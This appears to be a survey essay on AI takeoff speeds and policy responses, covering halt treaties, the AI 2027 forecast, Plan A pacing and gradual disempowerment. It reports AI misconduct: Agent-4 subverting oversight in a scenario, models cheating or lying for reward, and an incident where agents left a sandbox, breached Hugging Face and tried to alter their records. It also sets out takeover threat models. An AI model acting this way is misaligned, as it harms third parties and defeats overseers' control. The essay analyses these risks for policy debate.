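| More than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, in one place | Allowed only at monitored sites |

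The ban's threshold for training compute is one hundredth of the threshold in California's law, which regulates models above it but does not ban them. The ban would have prohibited DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model trained with about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. People could keep using existing models.

Sixteen Nvidia H100 AI chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations per second, together they would reach the monitoring threshold in about a week and the threshold for the ban in about two years. Small clusters could therefore break the monitoring rule, but they would be slow to build a banned model.

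Scher and colleagues would also ban research that leads toward superintelligence or makes the rules harder to verify. They consider this necessary because better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given level of ability about threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and could then be trained without monitoring. Narrow applications such as self-driving cars would remain legal.

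Intelligence agencies and police would locate existing chips, and inspectors would check how owners used them. Governments would interview researchers and protect whistleblowers. Export controls would keep chips and chipmaking equipment from countries outside the agreement. If a country still pursued superintelligence, the coalition would begin with diplomacy and sanctions, and its members could then take other measures to disrupt the project. It is hard to know whether inspectors could verify a ban.

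The halt might last for decades. It could end once alignment researchers had years of demonstrated success and broad agreement on methods that work for superintelligence, and once governments had strong controls against misuse. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify the agreement, so a reader can reject MIRI's 90% estimate and still support it.

They admit that the agreement would sacrifice useful AI, end the American lead, risk exposing secrets and create powers that governments could abuse. The political will to adopt it does not yet exist, so they suggest starting with transparency measures and adding restrictions in stages. However, waiting could make much more intrusive controls necessary. The draft controls training and assumes that no existing AI can do most AI research by itself. If one could, governments would also have to control how people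 used existing models.

A halt could also make a later takeoff harder. In 2021 Christiano said a hard takeoff was very likely if people held back from using AI to speed up AI research and later changed their minds. The ban on algorithm research would reduce this danger while the ban lasted, but the chips would remain if the agreement collapsed, and a country that broke it might need little time to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that dismantling the chips and the industry that makes them could extend the time needed to a decade or more. They decided against it so that people could keep the benefits of existing AI.

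## The view that takeoff will be fast but can be paced

If a halt to AI development collapsed, the world could be closer to a sudden takeoff than it was before the halt. Partly for that reason, some researchers who share much of Yudkowsky's alarm would rather pace development, limiting how fast capabilities grow without a permanent ban. They expect progress to be continuous, so weaker systems would give some warning of dangerous ones. But they also expect it to be too fast for people to cope with unless governments slow it at the critical stage.

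### Christiano's continuity argument

Paul Christiano's case for continuity starts from the claim that a slightly worse version of an invention is easier to work out than the invention itself. He therefore expects someone to build a slightly worse AGI before anyone builds the real one. *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) argued that the worse version would already transform the world, making economic growth almost as fast and military power almost as great as an incredibly intelligent AI would. A project that built the best system would therefore face rivals with systems nearly as good.

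Even Christiano's "slow" takeoff is fast, as a made-up example illustrates. Suppose superintelligence would make world output double every year. A slightly weaker system might make it double every 15 months, a still weaker one every two years, and so on back to today's rate of about 23 years. One system in this series would double output in four years. If that doubling comes before the first one-year doubling, the takeoff is slow by Christiano's output test, yet the economy is growing nearly six times as fast as it does now. One part of his essay is headed "Slower takeoff means faster progress," which he and Yudkowsky discussed in 2021.

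The argument is stronger about the order in which systems appear than about the time between them. If the slightly worse AGI came only three months before the real one, firms would have no time to reorganize around it, and output would hardly change. *Davidson on takeoff speeds* illustrates how continuous progress can still be steep by comparing it to the face of Mount Everest, where every point is only a little higher or lower than the points a millimeter away. In 2023 Davidson predicted about three years between AI that could do 20% of human jobs and AI that could do all of them, with significantly superhuman AI within another year.

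### The AI 2027 forecast

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario with a much quicker takeoff. In it, a fictional company called OpenBrain uses each AI system to help build the next. The company gradually becomes a corporation of AIs managed by a shrinking number of people. One system, Agent-4, begins to subvert their oversight while preparing to shape its successor.

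The takeoff forecast behind the scenario has four milestones. The last column of the table compares the speed of AI software progress with the speed people would achieve without AI.

| Milestone | What the AI can do | Date in the scenario | Research speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The programming in AI research, as well as the best human programmers but faster and more cheaply | March 2027 | 5 times |
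| Superhuman AI researcher | All the intellectual work of AI research, as well as the best people but faster and more cheaply | August 2027 | 25 times |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, far better than the best people | November 2027 | 250 times |
| Superintelligence | Every intellectual task, far better than the best people | December 2027 | 2,000 times |

At 5 times human speed, a year of progress takes about ten weeks. At 25 times it takes two weeks, and at 2,000 times it takes between four and five hours. Even if research stayed at each speed until the next milestone, the five months from March to August would contain about two years of human-speed progress, the three months to November about six years, and the last month about 21 years. That is about 29 years of progress in nine months, more than two-thirds of it in the final month.

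The forecasters estimated the dates by asking how long people alone would need to get from one milestone to the next, then shortening that time according to how much AI would speed them up. Nobody has observed a speed-up of 25 or 250 times, so these figures are judgments. The scenario also shows that a continuous takeoff can be fast. Each system improves on the one before, but nine months is too short for world output to double over four years first, unless output was already growing very quickly.

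The *AI 2027* group has since changed its dates more than once. In July 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for full automation of AI research was the end of 2028, according to the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. His colleague Eli Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher was about 2030. In November, the group concluded that this milestone would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. Its forecasters also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

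The change was mainly due to an estimate by METR, an evaluation organization, of how much AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic. Kokotajlo said that if METR is right, the acceleration is five months ahead of the one in *AI 2027*. He had given such a rise in the trends only about a 4% chance. The newsletter thezvi, which reported the new forecasts, agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

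### Christiano's warning

Christiano has also become much more worried about the near future. He helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method of training AI on people's ratings, and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In November 2026 he gave the three Hinton Lectures in Toronto, speaking for himself, and said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years and a meaningful risk within six to 12 months. By a takeover he means that AI systems would decide what happens on Earth, and a person could no more stop them than one person could stop the US military.

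Christiano thinks the chance of an AI takeover would be about 50% if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He expects the risk to be lower in practice because governments and companies will take some precautions, but he still considers it exceptionally high. He acknowledges that he has no quantitative model or comparable past cases from which to calculate these odds. They are a well-informed person's opinion, and he says others might put the risk at 10% or 90%.

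According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), Christiano argued that AI had produced more mathematical advances in October than people had seen in the previous decade. He asked what would happen if AI research sped up in the same way. Machine learning research is messier than mathematics and depends more on computing power, but it also attracts far more money and attention. He saw no evidence that progress would slow within four years. By then, he said, there could be billions of AI systems that think much faster than people and outperform the best of them at everything.

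He also worries about what training teaches these systems. Training rewards high scores, and models increasingly cheat or lie to get them. When developers penalize cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly.

One recent incident looked to Christiano like a small version of a takeover. OpenAI had given about 1,200 AI agents a series of hacking tests that they were supposed to complete alone. According to Chan and colleagues, the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a separate company, to obtain private information. They also tried to alter the records of what they had done. Christiano thinks an attempted takeover would follow almost the same course. The main differences were that these agents did not treat people as obstacles and did not aim to take full control.

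According to thezvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano wants developers to slow down now, before they reach the most dangerous stage, because they might be unable to slow down later. If a company built a very powerful AI and delayed its release for safety, someone might steal the system or the methods for building it. The company's risk assessments might also fail to detect when things started to go wrong. He therefore recommends pausing progress in the most advanced algorithms until security and alignment are ready.

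This uses continuity differently from his 2018 essay. Weaker systems have served as a warning, as he expected, but it may have come only a year or so before superintelligence, and it is useful only if people act on it.

### What Plan A would do

The most detailed proposal for pacing is *AI 2040*, subtitled "Plan A," which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. It presents its recommendation as a story in which superintelligence is delayed until 2040, and compares Plan A with four alternatives. In Plan D, AI companies race with little interference. In Plan C, the United States spends its lead over China on safety, which buys a few months. Plan B adds sabotage of Chinese AI to gain more time, and Plan S shuts down the development of new AI.

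Kokotajlo thinks a few months would not be enough to solve alignment. A misaligned system could hide its faults, so researchers would not always know what to fix. They might also have to start over several times with a different design. Safer designs may also be less efficient. For example, current models do much of their reasoning in text that people can read. A model that reasoned in its own internal code might be five times as efficient, but its plans would be much harder to check. A developer in a race would be tempted to switch, whereas one with several years to spare could keep the readable version.

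Plan A starts with a deal between the United States and China in 2029. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the material for the plan, explains the steps in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). The two governments first take joint control of the supply of new AI chips. Few companies can design or make these chips, so the governments can inspect the factories and order the companies to sell only to licensed customers. The governments then use sales records to trace existing chips, most of which are in data centers too large to hide.

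Next, the governments move the chips into licensed data centers where each country can audit the other's work. The monitoring equipment would take one or two years to develop. These measures would cover an estimated 98.5% of existing chips. Each government would regulate its own companies, and other countries would join later in return for access to AI and a share of the wealth. China has a reason to accept because it is behind and an enforced tie would improve its position.

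Companies would have to publish how they train their models, including records of activity in their training data centers, but customers' conversations would stay private. Outside researchers could then look for dangerous methods or hidden biases, and other companies could catch up. The plan is for many companies in several countries to reach a similar level, so that no company or government controls the only powerful AI.

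In the story, AI companies would have fully automated their research in 2030 without a deal. Instead, the two governments set a ceiling on AI capabilities and raise it together. They stop raising it in the mid-2030s, when AI matches the top human experts in practically every profession. Companies can still make more copies of these systems, but they can't build more capable ones.

Even this would transform the economy. The number of AI workers could double once or twice a year, and robots would let them do physical jobs as well. Growth reaches about 85% a year by 2032 or 2033, and governments then limit it to one doubling a year by restricting computing power and robots. Only 8% of Americans have paid jobs by 2036 or 2037, and the rest depend largely on a government payment to every citizen.

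At these growth rates, Plan A would turn a takeoff that is fast by Christiano's output test into one that is slow. If world output grows by 85% in one year, it needs to have grown by only about 8% over the previous three years to double within four. Output would therefore double over four years before it doubled within one.

### What ends the slowdown

The pause at expert level is supposed to last until AI systems have helped solve alignment. As 80,000 Hours describes the work, researchers would not trust the systems at first. AIs from different companies would monitor one another, and teams of testers would keep trying to defeat the monitoring. This would be easier with expert-level AI than with superintelligence because human experts could still judge most of its work.

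Researchers would then use the extra time to change how they train AI and to study its internal workings, until they had systems that were honest in every situation they could test. These systems might still behave badly in some new situation, but enormous numbers of them could work on alignment, looking for designs whose safety people could prove, or at least understand much better.

People would give AI the final say over the most dangerous decisions once they were very certain that the systems shared their goals. In Alexander's example, an aligned AI that controls the missiles refuses to obey a leader who attempts a coup or orders a nuclear attack for no reason. Elected leaders would still make ordinary policy. In the story this happens in 2040 and superintelligence soon follows, but Alexander says he chose the date for the sake of the narrative. He says that if the AIs reported needing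 until 2100 to make superintelligence safe, people should wait.

The authors also planned for the possibility that the deal would fail. After years of building data centers, countries could have ten or even a hundred times as much computing power, and a new race would be faster than the one the deal had prevented. Christiano had warned of the same danger in 2021.

Plan A would require countries to destroy the chips they added after the deal. Each government could hold a switch that disables the other's new data centers. The countries could also build these data centers abroad, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, where a rival could destroy them with less risk of starting a world war. Destroying the chips would remove the added computing power, but researchers would still know any better algorithms they had found.

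The authors put the chance that governments will adopt Plan A or something like it at only 5% to 20%. Kokotajlo gives a roughly 15% chance of total catastrophe even if they do. His group has run about 100 exercises in which people play governments, AI companies and the AIs themselves. About ten began with both countries already interested in a deal like Plan A, and these went much better on average, though a few still ended terribly. They provide little evidence about whether countries would make such a deal, because the organizers assumed that initial interest, which is the hardest step.

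### The objection that a slowdown wastes benefits

Some people think governments should not slow down a technology that could cure diseases and make everyone richer. Chan and colleagues, who recommend preparing limits on an intelligence explosion, accept that one could bring such benefits forward by years or decades. If superintelligence could cure cancer in 2031 and a slowdown delayed the cure, some people would die of cancer who could have been saved.

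According to Semafor, supporters of faster AI development criticized Plan A soon after it appeared. Kokotajlo replied that he is not against growth, but that people must avoid the risks if they want to enjoy it. Alexander argues that even with Plan A's slowdown, the world would change faster than most of the plan's critics imagine. He expects cancer cures by 2035 and economic growth of more than 100% a year, because billions of expert-level AIs would be working during the pause. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, adds that people could keep using today's models even if companies stopped building better ones, and that today's models alone could transform science and medicine.

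Rodriguez's point is easier to defend because it requires no forecast of future AI. Alexander's depends on AI no more capable than top experts producing very fast growth. That would require robots and factories as well as intelligence, because in Davidson's model there is a limit to how much thinking alone can raise output. If growth were much slower, superintelligence would also be further away, so the pause would forgo fewer of its benefits, but the controls on chips and research would be harder to justify.

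A more practical criticism concerns the terms of the deal. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that China would like Plan A because it would gain access to American algorithms and time to catch up, and that Washington would probably refuse for the same reasons. But Beijing would see a deal that kept America far ahead as an attempt to hold China back. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* welcomes the openness about training but objects that the plan has no real procedures for making decisions. The plan explains in detail how governments would monitor data centers, but they would also need a way to settle disputes about which systems are safe enough to build.

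### The objection that pacing still ends in superintelligence

People who want a halt object that Plan A only postpones the danger. MIRI's leaders think alignment might take several generations of researchers, so superintelligence in 2040 could be as deadly as superintelligence in 2030. In *Being Against Handoverism*, thezvi criticizes AI companies for having no good alternative to letting AI take charge. The only less doomed alternative thezvi knows of is not to build superintelligence. Plan A is open to the same criticism, since it ends by giving AI control over decisions that people could not take back.

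Kokotajlo agrees that ten years might be too short for human researchers working alone. He thinks a billion honest, expert-level AIs thinking 100 times as fast as people could plausibly solve the problem in a few years. But researchers would first have to make those AIs honest, which is a large part of the problem the AIs are supposed to solve. Kokotajlo replies that human-level systems are easier to check and contain, so researchers could make mistakes with them and recover.

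Kokotajlo's main argument against a shutdown is that it would eventually break down, and AI development would then resume at full speed. He also worries that a secret project would eventually overtake the legal ones if they had all stopped. Under Plan A, governments could let the legal projects advance just fast enough to stay ahead. He says he might support a shutdown if it proved more politically feasible and stable than his own plan.

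The two plans differ less if alignment proves very hard. Plan A lets the pause continue indefinitely, so it would not force governments to build superintelligence in 2040. But it plans for a pause of limited length because an agreement seemed unlikely to last. Alexander points out that New START, the nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, broke down in 2023 and expired in 2026. He also reports an estimate that a country using the 1.5% of chips that inspectors had missed could start its own intelligence explosion after somewhat more than a decade. If alignment took 30 years, Plan A would have to survive the same dangers it attributes to a shutdown, with many more chips in the world.

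The switches that disable data centers would help only if governments used them in time, and a government that wrongly thought a system was safe would have no reason to use them. Kokotajlo considers this a reasonable concern and says he would be very happy with a version of Plan A that banned new data centers and allowed more progress in algorithms. If that deal collapsed, countries would need years to build the hardware for a faster race, but until then they would have less computing power for safety research and the economy.

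## The view that takeoff will be soft and ordinary institutions can cope

Supporters of a halt or of pacing want governments to restrain AI development itself. Other researchers, several of them economists, think existing institutions can manage most of the danger. They expect AI to change the world by spreading through the economy, as electricity did, with many firms and countries sharing the gains. They think courts, tax offices and insurers can still deal with AI systems that cause harm if no system gets far ahead of the rest.

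These researchers disagree about speed. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan expects the main effects of AI to take decades, whereas Robin Hanson thinks the economy could one day double every month. Hanson's takeoff counts as soft because he expects the whole economy to speed up together.

### Hanson's case against a single winner

In the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky expected a few deep insights to make one AI better at almost everything. Hanson replied that ability comes from a huge number of separate innovations, most of them small, which spread as firms copy, buy and sell them. In his view, a project that made a discovery would gain a little, and its rivals would soon have the discovery too.

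The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014) quotes a later essay by Hanson, who had been an AI researcher for nine years. He wrote that he had never seen the choice between two reasonable designs make a huge difference, and that getting many details right mattered more. He argued that to learn much better than everyone else, a project would have to improve at hundreds of specific kinds of learning, which is very hard for a small team. Anders Sandberg similarly argued that as knowledge grows, a project needs specialists in more fields, so a small group cannot easily get ahead in all of them.

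Hanson also has an economic reason for doubting a runaway gain. In *Value Explosions Are Rare*, he describes a firm that adds a feature to its product, wins customers and uses the money to add another feature. Such loops exist, but they soon slow down. He allows two main exceptions. Destruction can spread from a small start, as when a fire in one room burns down a house. Improvements across the whole world economy also make further improvements easier, though Hanson admits he has no good model of why. Without one, it is hard to say how large a group must be before its gains reinforce one another, and a company with a billion AI workers might be large enough.

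The monthly doubling comes from Hanson's work on emulations, or uploaded minds. On The Jim Rutt Show, he estimated that an economy of emulations would double about once a month, compared with once every 15 years now, and that a typical emulation would think about 1,000 times as fast as a person. At that rate, output would grow about 4,000-fold in a year, too fast for ordinary legislatures to keep up. Emulations could run courts and legislatures at their own speed, but ordinary people could not follow what those institutions did.

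In November 2026, Hanson returned to the dispute with Yudkowsky in *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?* He asks whether an AI that becomes superhuman in a few key fields can then easily learn everything else, or whether developers must work on each field separately. If a country trained most of its people in mathematics, the best students could probably learn other hard jobs, but the country would not get rich by selling mathematical advice, because there is little demand for it and mathematical skill does little for productivity in other professions. Hanson bets that the same is true of AI. He thinks that even a runaway improvement in mathematics and coding would take decades to reach most of the economy.

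Today's AI gives each side some support. A single model can write essays, prove theorems and write programs, which looks more like general ability than a collection of separate skills. But Hanson suggests that AI got better at essays because developers had enormous databases of human writing, and at mathematics and coding because answers in those fields are easy to check. He sees much slower gains elsewhere. Rivals have also kept up so far, as he expected, since MIRI's researchers put Chinese companies only about six months behind American ones. However, a six-month lead would matter more if progress were faster, and Hanson accepts that one AI far ahead of the others in military and security coding could upset the balance of power.

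### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave the gradual view its best-known form in their April 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology." In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they explain that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. They think AI is as transformative as the Industrial Revolution, but that its effects must pass through several stages, the last of which is slow.

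Narayanan described the stages in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a talk at a machine learning conference in Seoul. Companies first make their models more capable, then turn them into products, such as coding agents. Early users then find out what works. Programmers, for example, began with "vibe coding," or letting an AI write software from loose instructions, and moved to more careful methods when that proved unsuitable for serious products. Finally, organizations, professions and laws adapt. Narayanan thinks this stage takes decades and has not really started, even in software.

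His main example is the electric factory. A steam-powered factory had one massive engine that drove every machine through gears and belts. Owners first replaced the engine with an electric one and kept everything else, which did not work well. They benefited from electricity only after they learned to deliver power wherever they needed it and arranged the building around an assembly line. That took about 40 years because it also required new labor laws and new ways of training and hiring workers.

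The economist Charles Jones has a more formal reason to expect delay. In *AI与我们的经济未来*, the Chinese translation of a journal article, Jones (2026) compares the economy to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. The weak links are tasks that people still do slowly while machines do the rest quickly. Suppose a new drug needs two years of design, six years of trials and two years to build a factory. If AI cuts the design time to a day, the drug still takes eight years.

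Jones does not think weak links would hold growth back forever. He thinks growth in American income per person, which has averaged about 2% a year for 150 years, could exceed 5% if AI eventually removed nearly all the weak links. At 5%, income would double in about 14 years instead of 35. That would be a historic change, but far slower than the four-year doubling in Christiano's slow takeoff. Jones also takes catastrophic risks such as engineered diseases and autonomous weapons seriously. He has since taken leave from Stanford to work for Anthropic.

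Narayanan and Kapoor's policy advice follows from their account of where harm occurs. If the damage depends on how people use AI, much of the defense can be placed where attacks would land, for example in better software security. They call this resilience and prefer it to limits on who may build powerful AI, because such limits are hard to enforce as training gets cheaper. Limits would also leave the world dependent on a few companies, so that one failure could do great damage. MIRI's researchers see the same fall in training costs but conclude that governments must also ban research into better algorithms. The disagreement is mainly about whether society could survive the first serious failure. Resilience is a good strategy against harms people can recover from but offers little protection against an AI that could take control of the world.

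### What progress since 2025 has changed

AI capabilities have advanced greatly since the essay appeared. In *What will more intelligence actually do for us?*, the economics writer Noah Smith notes that AI has disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old math problem, but that long-distance trucking employs slightly more people than it did a decade ago. Smith thinks AGI has arrived, yet finds that employment, productivity growth and daily life have changed surprisingly little. Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind, likewise calls the wider economy "almost remarkably unchanged."

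Software engineering is the best test so far. In a 2026 note, Narayanan recalls that a year earlier many people expected software output to explode and engineers to become obsolete once AI wrote nearly all the code. AI now writes nearly all the code on many teams, but these teams still need engineers and release software only moderately faster, and the benefit to users is unclear. Narayanan expects the same in AI research. People can give AI the tasks they can specify clearly, but they will keep the hard-to-specify work between those tasks.

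Slow economic change is weaker evidence for the normal-technology view than it seems, because people who expect a hard takeoff also predict slow change. Kokotajlo argued in 2020 that AI could become dangerous well before it had much effect on output. Companies have also had little time to adapt. A commenter on *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?* pointed out that most have not been through a single annual hiring plan since coding agents became clearly useful. New firms can build themselves around AI from the start, so they don't need to reorganize.

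Change could also come abruptly after a long delay. Imas and two colleagues distinguish an AI's competence at individual skills from its ability to coordinate with other agents. They argue that a lone agent, however skilled, fits into existing firms without changing them much. If agents learned to cooperate well enough, firms could grow far beyond the size at which human organizations become unmanageable, and the economy could change drastically. Electric motors could not reorganize a factory by themselves, so the factory example does not rule this out.

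In his talk, Narayanan defended the framework "unless and until" some discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement, makes AI's future effects unlike its past ones. METR's finding that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before does not show that such a discontinuity has happened, but it makes this main condition more important than it was in 2025. Narayanan replies that delegating tasks, automating them, automating a whole process and making faster progress are separate achievements, and that even the last falls short of an intelligence explosion. He also notes that individual scientists have become more productive while collective scientific progress has slowed by most measures. AI could make this worse if everyone uses similar models and their ideas converge.

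He does favor restricting one kind of development, a closed loop in which AI builds its successors without people. People need not approve every task, he says, but they need enough points of contact with the process to stay in control, and a closed loop would remove them. He therefore considers the loop a better target for regulation than the amount of computation used in training. *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee, supports laws against handing control of AI development to AI but warns that fear of the loop could lead governments to restrict ordinary uses of AI in research. Both positions leave regulators with a practical problem, because a company could remove people from the process gradually.

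### Doubts about an explosion

The writer and technologist Ramez Naam expects very rapid progress but no explosion in the near future. In September 2026, he argued that AI research is harder than tests of coding ability suggest. According to OpenAI's records, its models working without help succeeded about 80% of the time on research tasks that would take a person roughly 15 minutes. A self-improving system would have to complete a great many such tasks in sequence over weeks or months.

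Naam's other main reason is diminishing returns. Each increase in capability should speed up research less than the one before, while further progress needs more and more computing power and money. He estimates that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times as strong just to sustain itself. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, he adds that running more agents at once helps them solve many problems sooner but helps much less with harder ones. He accepts that a conceptual breakthrough could change this.

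Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reached a similar conclusion from data on research spending. According to *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026), they found that AI progress has accelerated but each unit of progress has cost more than the last. They also estimated an economic model of self-improvement and concluded that new ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Their finding of acceleration and METR's estimate both count against Naam's statement in September that he saw no sign of acceleration, though his argument about diminishing returns does not depend on that statement.

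Smith thinks this debate matters less than people suppose. If some level of AI capability would set off an explosion, slower progress would still reach it. Halving the speed might move the date from 2028 to 2030, or from 2032 to 2037. Only a complete halt would prevent the explosion, and Smith does not believe governments could manage one. Alignment research could not keep up once the explosion began, because the superintelligent AI would take over that research too.

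Smith also doubts that an explosion would differ much from what is already happening. In about three years, AI went from adding numbers unreliably to solving problems that no mathematician had been able to solve, and nobody counts that as an explosion. At the present rate, AI would surpass people in most fields within a fairly small number of years anyway. Its economic effects might still be uneven, because businesses tend to adopt a technology quickly once it pays for itself, and productivity in that industry then jumps and levels off.

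The argument about delay assumes that people could do little with a few extra years. Under Kokotajlo's plan, researchers would use those years to study expert-level AI before anyone built something stronger, so the value of the delay depends on whether their research would succeed. Smith's second argument is more convincing, but it weakens the case for relying on ordinary institutions. Even if Naam is right, legislatures and courts will have little time to adapt if steady progress produces superhuman AI within a few years.

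### Insurance and taxes

Hanson wants policies that do not depend on anyone's forecast, including his own. He proposes that AI companies carry liability insurance of about $100 billion for each large accident. If an insurer thought such an accident had a one-in-a-thousand chance each year, it would expect to lose $100 million a year and would charge somewhat more. If it thought the chance was one in ten, it would expect to lose $10 billion a year, and the premium might force the company to slow down or stop. Premiums could also rise as the danger grew, without new laws.

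The proposal would work best for accidents like the break-in at Hugging Face, which leave courts and insurers in place to settle claims. It would work less well for a catastrophe. At the survey's threshold of ten million deaths, $100 billion is only $10,000 per death, so the premium would greatly understate the harm. Insurers also have no past cases for calculating the chance of an AI takeover, and nobody could collect on a policy after human extinction.

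Hans Moravec saw taxation as a response to a slower danger. He thought that more efficient robots would squeeze people out of existence if governments did nothing, but that taxes could support human populations for a long time. He also wanted laws requiring AGIs to be programmed to be safe and obedient. Sotala and Yampolskiy report Sandberg's more cautious view that legal and economic controls would be inadequate alone but would strengthen a strategy that included other measures.

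### Could people retire on their property?

Hanson's most ambitious claim is that a shared legal system could protect people even from AI systems far more capable than they are. In *Prefer law to values*, a 2009 blog post, he asks readers to imagine having to move to another country. Most would care much more about useful trade and safety from theft than about how the inhabitants answered a survey on their values. He thinks people should choose AI systems the same way, and that while AIs are roughly as capable as people, the best ones would be skilled, law-abiding trading partners.

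Later, when people had little to sell, they would be like retirees, whose wealth young workers could combine to take but generally leave alone. AIs that respected property might likewise let people live on their savings. Even a small share could be enough, because if AI made world output 1,000 times as large and people kept 1% of it, they would have ten times what the whole world produces now.

A common argument for coexistence is that people and AIs could both gain from trade, even if AIs were better at every job. AIs would do the work where their advantage was greatest, and people the work where their disadvantage was smallest. Sotala and Yampolskiy reply that the resulting wage could be too low for people to live on. They cite the economic historian Gregory Clark's account of British horses. The number of working horses peaked at 3.25 million in 1901, and by 1924 engines had reduced it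 to fewer than two million. Clark wrote that there was always some wage at which all the horses could have kept working, but it was too low to pay for their feed. AIs might also find it profitable to eliminate people and trade with a more productive partner.

The example of the horses is strong evidence against relying on wages, but weaker evidence against Hanson's claim, because horses owned nothing and no court protected them. Many people also own very little, and they would be in the horses' position unless governments taxed the owners of AI to support them. The retirement Hanson describes therefore needs something like Moravec's taxes as well as secure property.

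It also needs a reason for powerful AIs to leave that property alone. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* starts from the obvious calculation that AIs would take it whenever it was worth more than the cost of stealing it plus anything its owner might produce. Hanson's answer is that AIs would need law to keep the peace among themselves. If the same law protected people, AIs that robbed them would weaken a system on which their own property depended. The post accepts this claim in part, though its author once found it unlikely.

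This could restrain a community of competing AIs, but they might not extend the same restraint to people. European colonists enforced property rights among themselves while taking land from the people they conquered. Like the survey's other integration proposals, the argument requires a soft takeoff.

Even AIs that never broke the law could ruin people. Sotala and Yampolskiy suggest that such AIs could sell addictive products or persuade people to accept one bad trade after another until they had almost nothing left. The AIs could also spread values that shifted power to themselves. Legislators could ban particular tricks, as consumer law does now, but only after understanding them.

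Some of Hanson's critics ask why people should settle for law. *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?* compares the benefits of trading with the world economy to those of a world economy whose greatest wish was to please you. The second would be far better, but Hanson doubts that anyone could safely bring it about. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, he considers David Chalmers's ideal of AIs that provably have good values and can only create successors that share them. He thinks even attempting this would require extremely strict controls over every later generation. He thinks it would be easier and safer for older generations to pay younger ones to keep particular loyalties and to enforce the contracts, as has often been done successfully.

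However, those precedents all involve humans, who already have some respect for agreements and for one another. A commenter on *Prefer law to values* observed that engineers who could make an AI value obedience to the law could presumably give it other values too. Obedience to the law may be easier to specify than everything people care about, but developers would still have to instill it reliably.

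## The view that a soft takeoff can also end in catastrophe

A slow takeoff gives people time to correct mistakes, but that time helps only while they still have the power to do so. Some researchers think people could lose that power over years or decades, without any sudden leap in AI. AI systems that ignore human values might outcompete those that respect them, institutions might stop needing people, or one project might turn a small lead into control of the world.

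*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) explains how people could survive but permanently lose control. They might be numerous and prosperous but have no meaningful influence over civilization's direction and no realistic way to regain it. Dependence on AI alone would not cause this, because people often delegate decisions while keeping the ability to change the goals, the rules or who is in charge.

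### Competition among AI systems

Sotala and Yampolskiy report an argument that a soft takeoff would be just as bad as a hard one. A soft takeoff would give many developers time to build AGIs, which would differ in how much they respected human values. An AGI that refuses to deceive customers, or waits for a person to approve its decisions, may lose business to one that deceives them or acts without approval. The less scrupulous AGI earns more, so its owners run more copies and other developers imitate it. Eventually most AGIs could be like it, even if nearly all were careful at first.

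Suppose that 1% of AI systems are careless, and that the ratio of careless to careful systems rises by 10% every month. The careless ones become the majority in just over four years without any system planning it.

Companies face the same pressure. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) summarizes a scenario from Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell in which companies automate their internal work to operate faster, then prefer to deal with other automated companies because those deals also close faster. Eventually the companies form a "production web" that supplies itself and needs neither human workers nor human customers, so it has no commercial reason to protect people. Critch has personally estimated a 50% chance that humanity will gradually hand over control in a way that leads to extinction.

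The argument depends on carelessness being an advantage. While people are still the customers, a system that cheats them may lose business, and courts can punish its owner. Carelessness is more likely to be an advantage in trade between AI systems and in war.

### Institutions that no longer need people

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people influence institutions explicitly, when they vote, strike or boycott a company, and implicitly, because institutions need their work and cooperation. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, and about 60% of GDP goes to labor. An economy like this has to produce much of what people want, because people do most of the work and buying.

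AI could weaken both kinds of influence in the following steps:

1. AI becomes able to do most work better or more cheaply than people.
2. Firms and governments that keep people in those jobs fall behind, so even reluctant ones replace them.
3. People lose their wages, and with them their spending power and the threat of a strike. Governments have less reason to keep them educated and content.
4. Institutions drift away from what people want, and each makes the others worse. For example, a company can spend its profits on lobbying against limits on automation, which raises its profits further.
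5. People can no longer command resources or change decisions, so they cannot reverse the process.

The process can start before AI is able to do a job. If students and employers expect AI to take over a profession, they have less reason to invest in training for it, which makes replacement more likely.

Governments need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. The historian Charles Tilly argued that this need pushed states to become more responsive to their citizens. A state that wanted productive workers and motivated soldiers had reason to provide schools and extend political rights. "Rentier states," which get much of their income from sources such as oil, depend less on their citizens and tend to be less accountable to them. A government funded by taxes on AI companies might also become less accountable. Even dictators need police and soldiers, who can refuse orders, but automated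 forces would remove this limit. AI surveillance might also stop protests before they began.

The comparison with oil states shows only a tendency, since Norway remained a democracy after it found oil. But Norway's government still needed human workers, officials and soldiers, and a government with advanced AI might not need them.

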